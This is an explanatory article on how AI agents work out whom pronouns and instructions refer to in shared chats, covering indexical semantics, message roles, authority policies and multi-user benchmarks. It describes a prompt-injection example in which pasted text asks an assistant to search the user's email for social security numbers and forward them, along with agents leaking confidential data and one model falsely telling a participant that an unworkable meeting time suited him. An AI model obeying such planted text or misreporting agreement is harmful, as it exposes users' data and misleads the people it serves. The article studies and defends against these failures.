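# How AI agents work out whom a pronoun or instruction refers to, and what happens when they get it wrong

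## How words pick out people, and what an agent sees of a conversation

Reference resolution means working out a word's referent, the person or thing it stands for on a given occasion. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as sending email or editing files, has to do it before it can follow almost any instruction.

In an invented example, Priya and Omar work at a small software company and share a group chat with an agent that can use the company's email and files. In the morning, Omar mentions that a client's staff and two outside reviewers are waiting for a draft report. The report is about a fault that a customer, Lena, found. After lunch, Priya writes to Omar in the chat, "Can you send them the draft and tell the user I approved it?"

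| Words | Possible referent | What the agent does on that reading |
|---|---|---|
| "you" | Omar | Nothing, since the request is his |
| | The agent | Sends the draft and the message itself |
| "them" | The client's staff | Emails the draft to the client |
| | The reviewers | Emails it to the reviewers, and the client keeps waiting |
| | Both groups | Emails it to everyone |
| "the user" | Lena | Writes to Lena |
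| | Whoever is using the agent | Posts a note in the chat, and Lena hears nothing |
| "I" | Priya | Reports Priya's approval |
| | Omar, if the agent has lost track of who wrote the message | Reports an approval that Omar never gave |
| | The agent, if it copies "I approved it" into its own email | Leaves Lena thinking that the agent approved the report |

If the agent assumes the request is addressed to it, there are still eighteen ways to combine the possible meanings of the other three expressions. Even if it chooses the best combination, it will be doing a job that Priya gave to Omar.

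### Indexicals and anaphors

"I" and "you" are indexicals, words whose referent depends on who is speaking, to whom, where and when. Much of the current theory of such words starts from Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, who separated two kinds of meaning. The first, character, is a rule that every competent speaker of the language knows. For "I" the rule is that the word refers to the speaker or writer. The second, content, is what the rule delivers on a particular occasion. Kaplan treats both as functions:

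- character: contexts → contents
- content: circumstances → extensions

A context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a world, and for "you" it must also include an addressee. A circumstance is a way things might be. An extension is the thing a word refers to or, for a whole sentence, its truth or falsity. When Priya writes "I approved it", the character of "I" and the context together determine that "I" refers to Priya, so the content of the sentence is that Priya approved the draft. Whether that is true depends on what she did. An agent can go wrong at either step. It can report that Omar approved the draft, which is a mistake about reference, or it can understand that Priya claims to have approved it but fail to notice that the claim is false because she opened the wrong file.

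Some indexicals depend more than others on the speaker's gestures or intentions. "I" depends on neither. On Kaplan's account, a man who sincerely believes he is somebody else still refers to himself when he says it. "That" and a pointing "he" are incomplete until the speaker adds a gesture or something similar. "You" normally refers to the addressee, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* notes that the speaker's intention plausibly helps to determine who the addressee is. This hardly matters in a two-person conversation, but it is most of the difficulty in Priya's chat, because the words of her message would be the same whether she meant Omar or the agent.

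Kaplan also observed that speakers in different contexts often have to switch indexicals to say the same thing. An agent that passes on Priya's approval, for example, must change "I approved it" to "Priya approved it".

"Them", by contrast, is probably an anaphor here, a word that takes its referent from elsewhere in the text, in this case Omar's message about who was waiting. (The same pronoun is an indexical when someone points across a room and says "ask them".) Working out what an anaphor refers to takes background knowledge, but that knowledge gets in the way with "I". Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, illustrate this with the sentence "John told Bill that he should get promoted". "He" most naturally refers to Bill if John is a humble and supportive colleague, and to John if he is arrogant and jealous. If "I" replaces "he", John's personality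 no longer matters, because "I" can only refer to the person uttering the sentence. The language models they tested were much better with "I" than with "you".

Philosophers disagree about what makes one reading of "them" correct. Proposals include the speaker's intention, the most salient thing in the situation, and the cues that an attentive hearer would pick up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey King holds that the referent must be both what the speaker intends and what an attentive hearer would take the speaker to intend. The disagreement matters for testing agents because a test needs an answer key. Suppose Priya meant the client, but everything in the chat pointed to the reviewers. An agent that chooses the reviewers is wrong if the key is based on her intention, but right if it is based on what an attentive hearer would conclude. On King's view, neither the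 client nor the reviewers are the referent, so the item does not belong in the test.

"The user" is a description, not a pronoun or one of the indexicals on Kaplan's list, and it picks out whoever fits it. Several people at a software company fit the description, so a hearer has to use context to work out who is meant, much as students who hear a teacher say "every student has a pencil" understand that she means the students in their classroom.

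### What quotation does to "I" and "you"

Direct quotation makes an indexical such as "I" refer to the quoted speaker rather than the person actually speaking, and Kaplan held that English has no other device that does this. He gives a pair of sentences that he credits to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: *Otto said "I am a fool"* and *Otto said that I am a fool*. "I" refers to Otto in the first sentence and to whoever utters the second. Other languages allow this shift without quotation marks, as Oğuz and colleagues note of Turkish, so a rule written for an English-speaking agent does not carry over to them unchanged.

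Whether a message quotes someone directly or indirectly can change who should receive a document. If Omar writes to the agent: *Priya said, "You can send it to me,"* the recipient is Priya, and "you" is whoever she was talking to, perhaps Omar. If he writes *Priya said that you can send it to me*, the recipient is Omar and "you" is the agent.

People often paste or forward text in chats and emails without quotation marks, so one person's words appear inside another person's message. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The last line of the pasted text contains a request to search "my email" for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. Because the line appears unquoted in the user's message, "my email"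 would ordinarily mean the user's own mailbox. If the article had been in quotation marks, "my" would have referred to its unknown author. OpenAI recommends that the assistant draft the summary and ask whether the user really wants the search.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) pointed out in *Forms of Talk* that the person who utters words need not be the person in whose name they are spoken, and that syntax does not require the two to be the same. An agent can therefore know who sent a message and still not know whom "I" refers to.

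Dynel (2014), in *On the Part of Ratified Participants*, distinguishes the addressee from what she calls the third party, a recognised member of the conversation whom the speaker is not addressing. A bystander can follow the conversation without being a member of it. When Priya writes to Omar, the agent is a third party, and an administrator with access to the chat is a bystander. Dynel adds that someone who would commonly count as a bystander becomes a third party if the speaker also intends to communicate something to that person. Priya might address a request to Omar and also want the agent to note that she has approved the draft. The agent should then take in the information and leave the request to Omar.

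### What reaches the model

A language model receives this social arrangement only as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles the sequence from the chat, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier actions. It also carries out the model's tool calls. The harness marks where each message begins and ends and gives it a message role, a label for where the text came from.

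The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has five roles. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" marks messages from the company that built the application, "assistant" marks the model's own output, and "tool" marks the output of programs the model calls. "User" marks input from end users, but OpenAI also describes it as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The application, not the model, sets the role. Roles also carry different degrees of authority, which is separate from who is speaking.

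Besides a role and content, a message in this scheme can have a recipient, settings and a flag marking the end of the assistant's turn. The recipient is a tool or function, such as a web browser, so it does not record which person a remark was meant for. The list has no field for the sender's name. OpenAI cautions that some of these definitions may cover features its public interface does not yet have. It has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe small edits and changes on other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

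ChatGPT's group chats allow up to 20 people, according to FutureCIO's *OpenAI rolls out group chats in ChatGPT*. A developer who builds something similar has to decide how the model will tell those people apart. A harness might file every human message under "user" and drop the names. If Omar then writes "I've finished the draft" and Priya writes "I approved it", the model receives two "user" messages, each with an "I". Kaplan noted the underlying problem in a footnote, where he wrote that a person can hear "I" twice and understand the word, yet not know whether it refers to the same person both times. The rule for "I" needs a speaker as input, so a model without the names can't identify Priya as the approver just by understanding English better.

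The obvious fix is to write each sender's name at the start of the message. This helps a good deal, but the name is ordinary text, so anyone in the chat can type "Priya:" before their own sentence. The "assistant" label also doesn't prove that the model wrote a message, because developers can include assistant messages that the model never produced.

An agent can also lose messages because a conversation is too long. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are left. Priya's "them" depends on what Omar wrote that morning. If the system has cut his message, the model no longer has the text that "them" refers back to, though Priya can still scroll up and read it.

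The label "user" can also be confused with the ordinary noun. When Priya says "the user", she means a customer, but in the model's input "user" is the label on Priya's own message. OpenAI's document sometimes uses the word as shorthand for "user or developer", and it acknowledges that a model inside another company's application cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. An agent that responds to "tell the user" by posting in the chat has picked a sense of the word that its input made prominent.

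### Handing the job to a second agent

If Priya did mean the agent, and it passes the email work to a second agent by forwarding her sentence word for word, the instruction changes meaning. The harness delivers the sentence to the second agent as a "user" message, so "you" is now the second agent. Going by the label, "I" is the first agent, which wrote that message. "The user" may now be the first agent too, because it has the user's place in the new conversation. "Them" has no antecedent, because the first agent didn't forward Omar's message from the group chat.

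A sound handover replaces context-dependent words before passing on the instruction. It specifies the file and the addresses at the client, and it names the people, as in "tell Lena that Priya approved it." OpenAI asks an assistant that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents operate under the same agreed scope. Its suggested sample record for that scope has fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and constraints on tools, plus a free-text field, where the names of the people involved would have to go.

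### Wrong targets and true ambiguity

A wrong-target action is the right kind of action done to the wrong person, file or record. For example, the agent emails the draft to the reviewers when Priya meant the client. Deleting the draft would be a different sort of error, because Priya asked for nothing like it. Wrong-target actions are easy to miss in a log because each step looks normal. In this example, the agent had permission to send email, sent the right file and used a valid address.

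Only some of these errors were avoidable with the information available. A reference is truly ambiguous when the instruction and the available records leave more than one possible referent, so the agent can settle it only by asking. Priya's "them" is truly ambiguous if both groups were waiting for the same draft and nothing else in the chat or the files favours either, even if she had a specific group in mind. If the draft's cover page carries the client's name, the records favour one reading and the agent should have looked. The harness that drops names is a third case. The model cannot tell who "I" is, but the chat service still has the sender on record. The fix is to pass that record to the model, because asking Priya would only hide the software fault.

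### An alignment problem or a capability error

Alignment research asks whether an AI system pursues the aims that the people responsible for it want it to pursue. On one view, this includes the problem of mistaken reference. An agent is supposed to help its principals, the particular people whose instructions it is meant to act on. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names the company itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users as principals. An agent that mistakes Omar for Priya can serve the wrong person however willing it is to help. OpenAI's classification of risks similarly places misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", with the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The same category covers an assistant that a third party has misled.

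The opposing view is that this is an ordinary capability error, like misreading a date. A human assistant who emails the wrong Chris is careless or badly informed, not disloyal. The agent had the right aim, to do what Priya asked, but was mistaken about what she had asked. If so, better language understanding and better records should reduce the errors without changing the agent's aim.

An action aimed at the wrong target can fall under either of two OpenAI categories, depending on where the mistake occurred. An agent that thinks "them" means the reviewers, when the user meant the client, has misunderstood the task. An agent that correctly settles on the client but picks the wrong line from the address book has made what OpenAI calls an "execution error", a mistake in carrying out a task the assistant understood. Either mistake may send the same draft to the same stranger.

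People disagree about whether this mistake is a capability error or an alignment problem, largely because they describe the agent's goal differently. The agent kept its goal despite the mistake if that goal is described as "help whoever is entitled to instruct me", but not if it is described as "help Priya", because the agent was in fact working for someone else. A developer who sees a capability error will measure how often it happens and expect the rate to fall as models improve, while one who sees an alignment problem will also ask whether the agent should have been acting at all while it was unsure whom it was acting for.

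## Deciding whose instruction counts when several people share an agent

An agent can correctly identify who wrote an instruction and whom and what it refers to, and still be wrong to follow it because the writer had no authority to give it. Suppose Omar asks the agent to send the draft to the client, Priya asks it to wait, and the agent sends it. A tester can't judge whether that was right without knowing whether Omar may release drafts and whether Priya can overrule him. A tester who settles those questions after seeing the result can choose answers that justify almost anything the agent did.

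The answer key therefore has to be written first. It lists the principals, what each may order, and what the agent may tell each of them. These permissions don't always match. An accountant may see every salary but have no power to change any, and Priya may have a reason for holding the draft that Omar has no right to hear.

### Authority, private context and utility

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, turn these facts into a decision problem. Each user *i* has an authority level *pᵢ*, a private context *Cᵢ* (background, preferences and secrets that other users can't see) and a utility function *Uᵢ*, which scores how well an action *a* serves that user. The agent should choose the action that solves

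maximise Σ *wᵢ Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

Here *wᵢ* is a priority weight that somebody outside the model assigns to user *i*. *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ is the shared information, such as a team calendar. Π is the policy, and *F* is the set of actions it permits. A precedence rule in the policy forbids the agent from satisfying a lower-authority request at the expense of a conflicting higher-authority one. An access-control rule lets the agent reveal information from *Cᵢ* only to the principals the policy authorises.

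Suppose Priya is a manager, with authority 6 on the ten-point scale that Yang and colleagues use, and Omar is a senior engineer, with authority 4. Omar asks the agent to send the client the draft today and to write a 100-word summary for the project log. Priya asks it to hold the draft until Monday. She has told the agent in a private session that this is because the client hasn't paid its last invoice, which only she and the accountant are allowed to know.

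The instructions to send the draft and to hold it conflict, and under the precedence rule, the agent can't send it. Writing the summary doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the agent should hold the draft and write the summary. If Omar asks about the delay, the agent may tell him that Priya wants the draft held, but it may not mention the invoice.

The precedence rule removes sending from the permitted actions before any scores are added up, so the agent holds the draft even when weights alone would favor sending it. Suppose two more engineers at level 4 also want the draft sent, the weights equal the authority levels, and each person who gets their way counts as a utility of 1. Sending then scores 12 and holding scores 6.

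Yang and colleagues use F1 to score how well the agent chooses which requests to accept. F1 is twice the number of requests the agent rightly accepted, divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted.

| Requests the agent accepts | What went wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, summary | Nothing | 1.00 |
| Send, hold, summary | It accepted two requests that it can't both satisfy | 0.80 |
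| Hold | It ignored Omar altogether | 0.67 |
| Send, summary | It ranked Omar above Priya, or mixed up who wrote what | 0.50 |

The agent in the bottom row may have misunderstood the ranking or swapped two names, and its F1 is the same either way. The agent that scores 0.80 may also email the client against Priya's orders, while the one that scores 0.67 only leaves out a summary. A company that cares about such emails should count them separately.

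### How 26 models scored

The benchmark that Yang and colleagues built on this formulation, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios, all with invented people.

- In instruction following, between two and ten users with stated authority levels make requests. One set of 304 cases tests which requests the model accepts. A second set tests whether it carries out the valid ones, using constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.
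- In access control, with 216 cases, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of authorised users. Others may falsely claim to be authorised, press it for an urgent answer or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who got nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who got what they asked for.
- In meeting coordination, also with 216 cases, the model must find a time that suits every required participant. In half the cases people give their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask.

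Each scenario fixes the weights and rules, so the benchmark measures whether a model complies with a stated policy, not whether the policy is good. Yang and colleagues warn against copying their authority hierarchy into a real office, since ranking people by seniority alone can reinforce existing power imbalances.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
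|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The best models chose the right requests nearly every time, and newer models may do better. But when users' requests conflicted instead of being compatible, the share of constraints met fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

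The privacy scores are misleading without the utility scores. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it also failed to serve about four in ten authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem, scoring 97.5 for utility but 77.3 for privacy. Leaks also built up over a conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A test that stopped after one question would have missed most of the leaks.

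Meetings were hardest. In one transcript, a participant called Rupert said he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B wrote that the group had agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too.

Three paid annotators rated each of 60 sampled cases from the access-control and meeting scenarios on whether the response broke the stated policy or goal. Overall, 94.4% of their ratings were at least four out of five. This supports the answer key for those two scenarios, although the annotators checked only a sample of the items.

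The harness in these tests labelled every request with its sender, so the scores don't measure how well a model handles missing names or an unclear "them". Because the interfaces had no separate role for each person, Yang and colleagues put all the requests under one "user" role and tried marking each sender's name with "says", a colon, or XML tags. The format made little difference in the access-control tests.

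### How much of the trouble comes from having several people

An agent that serves one person can also fail on long instructions and hard scheduling problems. To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues reran parts of the benchmark with fewer speakers on four of the older models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

In the meeting tasks, Yang and colleagues let a single organiser speak for everyone, keeping the calendars and constraints the same. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across all models. In the version where availability was known from the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 66.4% to 89.7%. They conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But a single organiser also spares the agent from bargaining with several simulated participants, which may explain part of the gain. When a weaker model played those participants, success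 rates fell by 3 to 28 points.

In the tests of conflicting instructions, giving the model only a top-ranking user's request raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 5.8. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7.1 points. Confusion between users can't explain that drop, because only one user's request was left.

Testing an agent with one person at a time doesn't reliably show how it will behave in a group. When Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers from the access-control cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets better, but GPT-5.2, which had leaked none in the group, leaked them in 32% of conversations. It also served almost every authorised user who spoke to it alone, compared with 60% in a group.

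They also gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. The other three models followed the stated levels. An office that puts a junior employee in charge of releasing drafts should test its agent on that case.

Writing the policy into the prompt did not reliably help either. A prompt that listed identities, roles and authority, and gave a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

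### Putting the rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, enforce the policy in the harness instead. Their system adds four parts around an unchanged model:

1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up each user's authority and permissions in the declared policy before the model generates anything.
2. The Mediator uses a model call to write a plan for each user, such as granting a request or refusing it and offering other help. The harness supplies the authority levels and permissions, and the Mediator's instructions forbid it to change them.
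3. The Workers are separate model calls, one per user. Each receives that user's request, the plan and the permitted context, without the other users' histories.
4. The ComplianceChecker, again ordinary code, searches every reply for protected text and replaces a leaking reply with a fixed refusal. In instruction-following tasks it checks the constraints and returns any failures for revision.

They ran the access-control and instruction-following parts of Muses-Bench with and without the harness.

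| Model | Authorised requests served | Accuracy when users conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% → 99% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72% → 99% | 85% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 99% | 58% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% → 59% | 31% → 78% |

All four models scored 100% for privacy, but that result was close to automatic because the checker blocks any reply to an unauthorised user that contains a protected string, and the test counts leaks by looking for the same strings. A reply that spelled out a salary in words could get past both. Before the checker was applied, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2% for privacy, compared with 92.6% without the harness, and Gemini's score also barely changed. Giving each user a separate model call therefore did little to stop leaks in those two models.

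It improved usefulness more. The checker did not contribute to the rise in authorised requests served, so the plans and the separate calls are the likely cause. When users' instructions were compatible, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 42% to 83% before the checker triggered any revisions, and to 91% after them.

In Fan and colleagues' test of DeepSeek on access control, the harness made about 51 model calls per case instead of 6 and used five times as many tokens. The average case still finished sooner, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the Workers run at the same time.

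Separating the users can also cut Priya's "them" off from Omar's message, just as forwarding her sentence to a second agent did. The harness would therefore have to replace "them" with the names before dividing up the conversation. Fan and colleagues have not yet tested actions with outside effects, such as emailing several recipients, where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

### Who can actually bring an outcome about

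A policy can give Priya the final word on releasing drafts while the software lets the agent email them without her approval. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such gaps. It uses "principal" more broadly than Anthropic does, to mean any entity that a system grants authorisations to and can trace the use of those authorisations back to. This includes the agent itself and a second model that reviews its actions.

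An authority signature describes which operations a principal may perform, which binding decisions it may make, which resources these cover, and any approvals involved. In the paper's banking example, one case handler can pay a client directly, while another, with a different signature, can only request the payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve it. At Priya's company, Omar's signature might let him edit drafts and request their release, and Priya's might let her approve it.

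Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest groups of principals that can bring about each outcome. They did this for 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, in 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

Codex could reach 597 of the 599 outcomes in its approval modes and all of them with Full Access. The modes differed more in who had to take part. The assistant alone could reach 53% of the outcomes in the approval modes and all of them with Full Access. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing but leaves the command line open. It reached the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode, and a single principal was enough for each.

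Chen and colleagues also score each principal. It earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, 1/3 if it needs two, and nothing if it can't help. Codex's assistant in the mode that asks a person for approval can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

When the assistant starts a copy of itself for a subtask, the copy also scores 0.764. It holds the same authority and adds no check on the original. A required reviewer does add a check. When Gemini CLI's default mode included a reviewing model, the average number of principals needed for an outcome rose from 1.86 to 2.84, while the number of reachable outcomes stayed the same.

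None of these figures measures a reduction in mistakes. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer equally, however carelessly it reviews, and note that people accept most permission prompts. Requiring Priya to approve an email before it goes out won't catch a wrong recipient if she doesn't read the address.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A company that builds on another company's model inherits the rules set by the model's maker. OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand people's intentions as well as interpret specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. In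 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's "operator" roughly corresponds to OpenAI's "developer". In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), users are the people or agents who interact with the model outside the operator's standing instructions. Whether a party is an operator or a user depends on its place in the conversation, so someone who builds an app and then uses it can be both.

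OpenAI and Anthropic treat instructions inside quoted or retrieved text in much the same way. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the 2024 version that the model must treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets a user or developer give such text authority by saying so in unquoted text, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a file. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to note that a shared email contains instructions, but not to obey them as if the user had given them.

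How much authority a message from another agent has depends on that agent's role. For Anthropic, another agent can be an operator, a user or an outsider, such as the agent on the other side of a negotiation. When Claude hands work to subagents, it acts as their operator or user and treats what they return as information rather than instructions. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave the approval. OpenAI's 2024 ranking puts tool outputs below users, so a second agent called as a tool can't give the model orders. But a harness that labels the second agent's messages "user" would give them a user's authority, whoever wrote them.

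### When several people are all "the user"

Ranking developers above users doesn't settle a dispute between two users. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 rules resolved conflicts between instructions at the same level of authority by favouring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones. This works when one person changes her mind, but in a group chat it favours whoever typed last, so Omar could cancel Priya's hold by writing after her.

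Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Such context may help an agent work out which draft Priya means, but the agent won't learn from it whether she outranks Omar unless somebody has recorded that.

Anthropic deals with shared use more directly by letting an operator tell Claude how to prioritise users and give each one authority over a different area, such as project design or resource allocation. That covers Priya and Omar if the operator has written such instructions. Otherwise the agent has no rule for two users of equal rank, for one user who cancels another's request, or for information that one user gave it in private. It also relies on the harness to confirm that the person typing as Priya is Priya.

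### What to write down for each deployment

Whoever deploys a shared agent can fill most of these gaps before testing starts. The example entries are for Priya and Omar's company.

| Fact to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The model, its version and its maker's current rules | The exact model name, and the date of the published rules |
| Who may instruct the agent | Priya and Omar, identified by their chat accounts |
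| Who can post without instructing it | Client guests and the calendar bot |
| What each person may order | Omar may request edits and summaries; only Priya may release a draft |
| Who prevails in a conflict | Priya on releases; between equals, the agent waits and asks both |
| Who may cancel an instruction | The person who gave it, or Priya |
| What the agent may tell each person | Omar may know that a draft is on hold; only Priya and the accountant may know about unpaid invoices |
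| Where the agent replies | In the group for shared work, and privately for anything confidential |
| How the model learns who sent a message | The chat service fills in the sender; a name typed in the message doesn't count |
| What local terms refer to | "The user" means a customer, and "the client" means the firm that ordered the report |
| The standing of quoted, forwarded and retrieved text | Information only, unless an authorised person adopts the instruction |
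| Whom each other agent acts for | The scheduling agent acts for Omar and can't approve anything |
| Every route to a sensitive outcome, and who must take part | Email needs Priya's approval; the agent has no command line that could send it another way |
| Who takes over when somebody is away | A named deputy, with start and end dates |
| What happens when the records don't settle a case | The agent holds the action and asks the person who owns the decision |
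| How somebody can challenge a decision | Omar can ask which rule the agent applied and have Priya review it |

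## Testing how models read "I" and "you" and who is being addressed

Once a developer has an answer key, they can start with tests that don't involve email, files or other tools. The model reads a short passage and answers a question, such as whom "you" refers to. A model that fails will probably make the same mistakes when it handles email, though passing doesn't prove that an agent will act on the right person.

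### Quotation marks and misleading context

In June 2025, Oğuz and colleagues released the English Indexical Dataset, a set of 1,600 multiple-choice questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". It has 100 sentences for each word, and each sentence appears in four versions, with or without quotation marks around the reported words and with one of two background stories. One story makes it natural to connect the word with the person speaking, and the other with the person whose words the speaker is reporting. The story shouldn't affect the answer, which depends only on whether the reported words are in quotation marks.

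In one item, a student called Stephen talks about his friend Adam before their final exams, and the question is who will get good grades.

| Background story | Last sentence | The story favours | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam knows how hard Stephen works and encourages him | Adam thinks that I will get good grades on the final exams. | Stephen | Stephen |
| Adam beats everyone in class and brags about it | Adam says that I will get good grades on the final exams. | Adam | Stephen |
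| Adam encourages Stephen | Adam says "I will get good grades on the final exams". | Stephen | Adam |
| Adam brags | Adam says "I will get good grades on the final exams". | Adam | Adam |

The first sentence has "thinks" where the others have "says", although only the story and the quotation were supposed to vary. If a model gets the first version right and the third wrong, the verb could be part of the reason.

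GPT-4o wrote the items, and Oğuz and colleagues checked a quarter of them. They then tested GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. On unquoted "I", the four models averaged 99%. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged above 94%, and Claude averaged 89%. DeepSeek V3 scored 17% on quoted sentences when the story favoured the speaker, as in the third row, where it usually answered "Stephen" although Adam was talking about himself. Its best score on quoted sentences was 78%. An agent with this fault might read *Priya said "I will pay the invoice"* in a message from Omar and record that Omar had promised to pay.

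All four models scored lower on the items about "you", which follow the same design. In one typical item, Jerry tells Ryan about a conversation in which Dylan told Samuel that Gregory had seen "you" at a conference. "You" means Samuel if Dylan's words are in quotation marks and Ryan if they aren't. The models tended to choose whichever man the story placed at the conference. Quotation marks also lowered their scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 92% of the unquoted items right but did no better than the others on the quoted ones.

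The "tomorrow" scores are harder to trust because the sample items in the paper have their answer labels reversed. Oğuz and colleagues report that the models almost always chose the "non-shifted" reading, in which "tomorrow" is the day after the speaker is talking, but the samples give "did it in the past" as the non-shifted answer. If the scoring used those labels, the models were choosing the opposite reading. The samples for "you" contain the same reversal, but the "you" results suggest that the scoring was sound, because reversed scoring would mean that the models chose Samuel less often when the story favoured him. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check the labels.

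Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published results for them on this dataset. The closest recent test, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation* (2026), included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but it covers words such as "this" and "that". The 17% figure is therefore a reason to test a current model on quoted speech, but it doesn't predict how that model will do. Rerunning the dataset takes only 1,600 short prompts.

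*Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) tested models on Turkish before the English dataset appeared. In Turkish, the type of clause determines whether "I" can refer to the person whose speech is being reported. Several models, including GPT-4o, did very poorly. The test sentences left the pronoun out, as Turkish allows, which may have made them harder.

### Addressees in three-person discussions

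The passages in the English dataset make it clear whom the speaker is addressing, but in a group chat or a meeting, the model often has to work that out. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on this with casual three-person discussions in Japanese. For each of 387 turns, the model had to name the person the speaker was addressing or answer that it was no one in particular.

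GPT-4o was right on 313 of the 387 turns, or 80.9%. But only 75 of the turns had a particular addressee, so a program that always answered "no one in particular" would have been right on the other 312, or 80.6%.

| | Named the right person | Named the wrong person | Answered "no one in particular" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a particular addressee | 9 | 6 | 60 | 75 |
| Turns without one | – | 8 | 304 | 312 |

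GPT-4o identified the addressee in 9 of the 75 turns that had one, or 12%. It named someone in 23 turns and was right in 9 of them. Nearly all of its correct answers were for turns that had no addressee.

The overall figure is misleading because of the base rate, the share of cases in which each answer is correct. When one answer is correct four times out of five, a model can score about 80% by giving that answer almost every time, regardless of the conversation. An agent that behaved like this in Priya's chat would miss most of the requests people made to it, even though its developer would see a score of 80.9%.

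One remedy is to average the success rates on the two kinds of turn. GPT-4o got 12.0% of the addressed turns right and 97.4% of the others, an average of 54.7%. The program that always gives the same answer gets 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. A developer should still look at the two rates separately, because ignoring requests and answering remarks meant for other people require different fixes.

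When Inoue and colleagues also told GPT-4o where the participants were looking, its accuracy fell to 75.2%, below that of the fixed answer. A model that starts naming people more often could find more of the 75 addressees and still lose accuracy overall, because it could also wrongly name someone on the other 312 turns. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the gaze information was harmful.

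### English meetings, with people for comparison

In *Resolving "You" in Multi-Party Dialog* (2007), Gupta, Niekrasz and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the general "you" (as in "you never know") from a "you" that refers to someone in a meeting. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 58% for always giving the more common answer. When "you" did refer to someone, the classifier correctly identified who was meant 47% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the next speaker.

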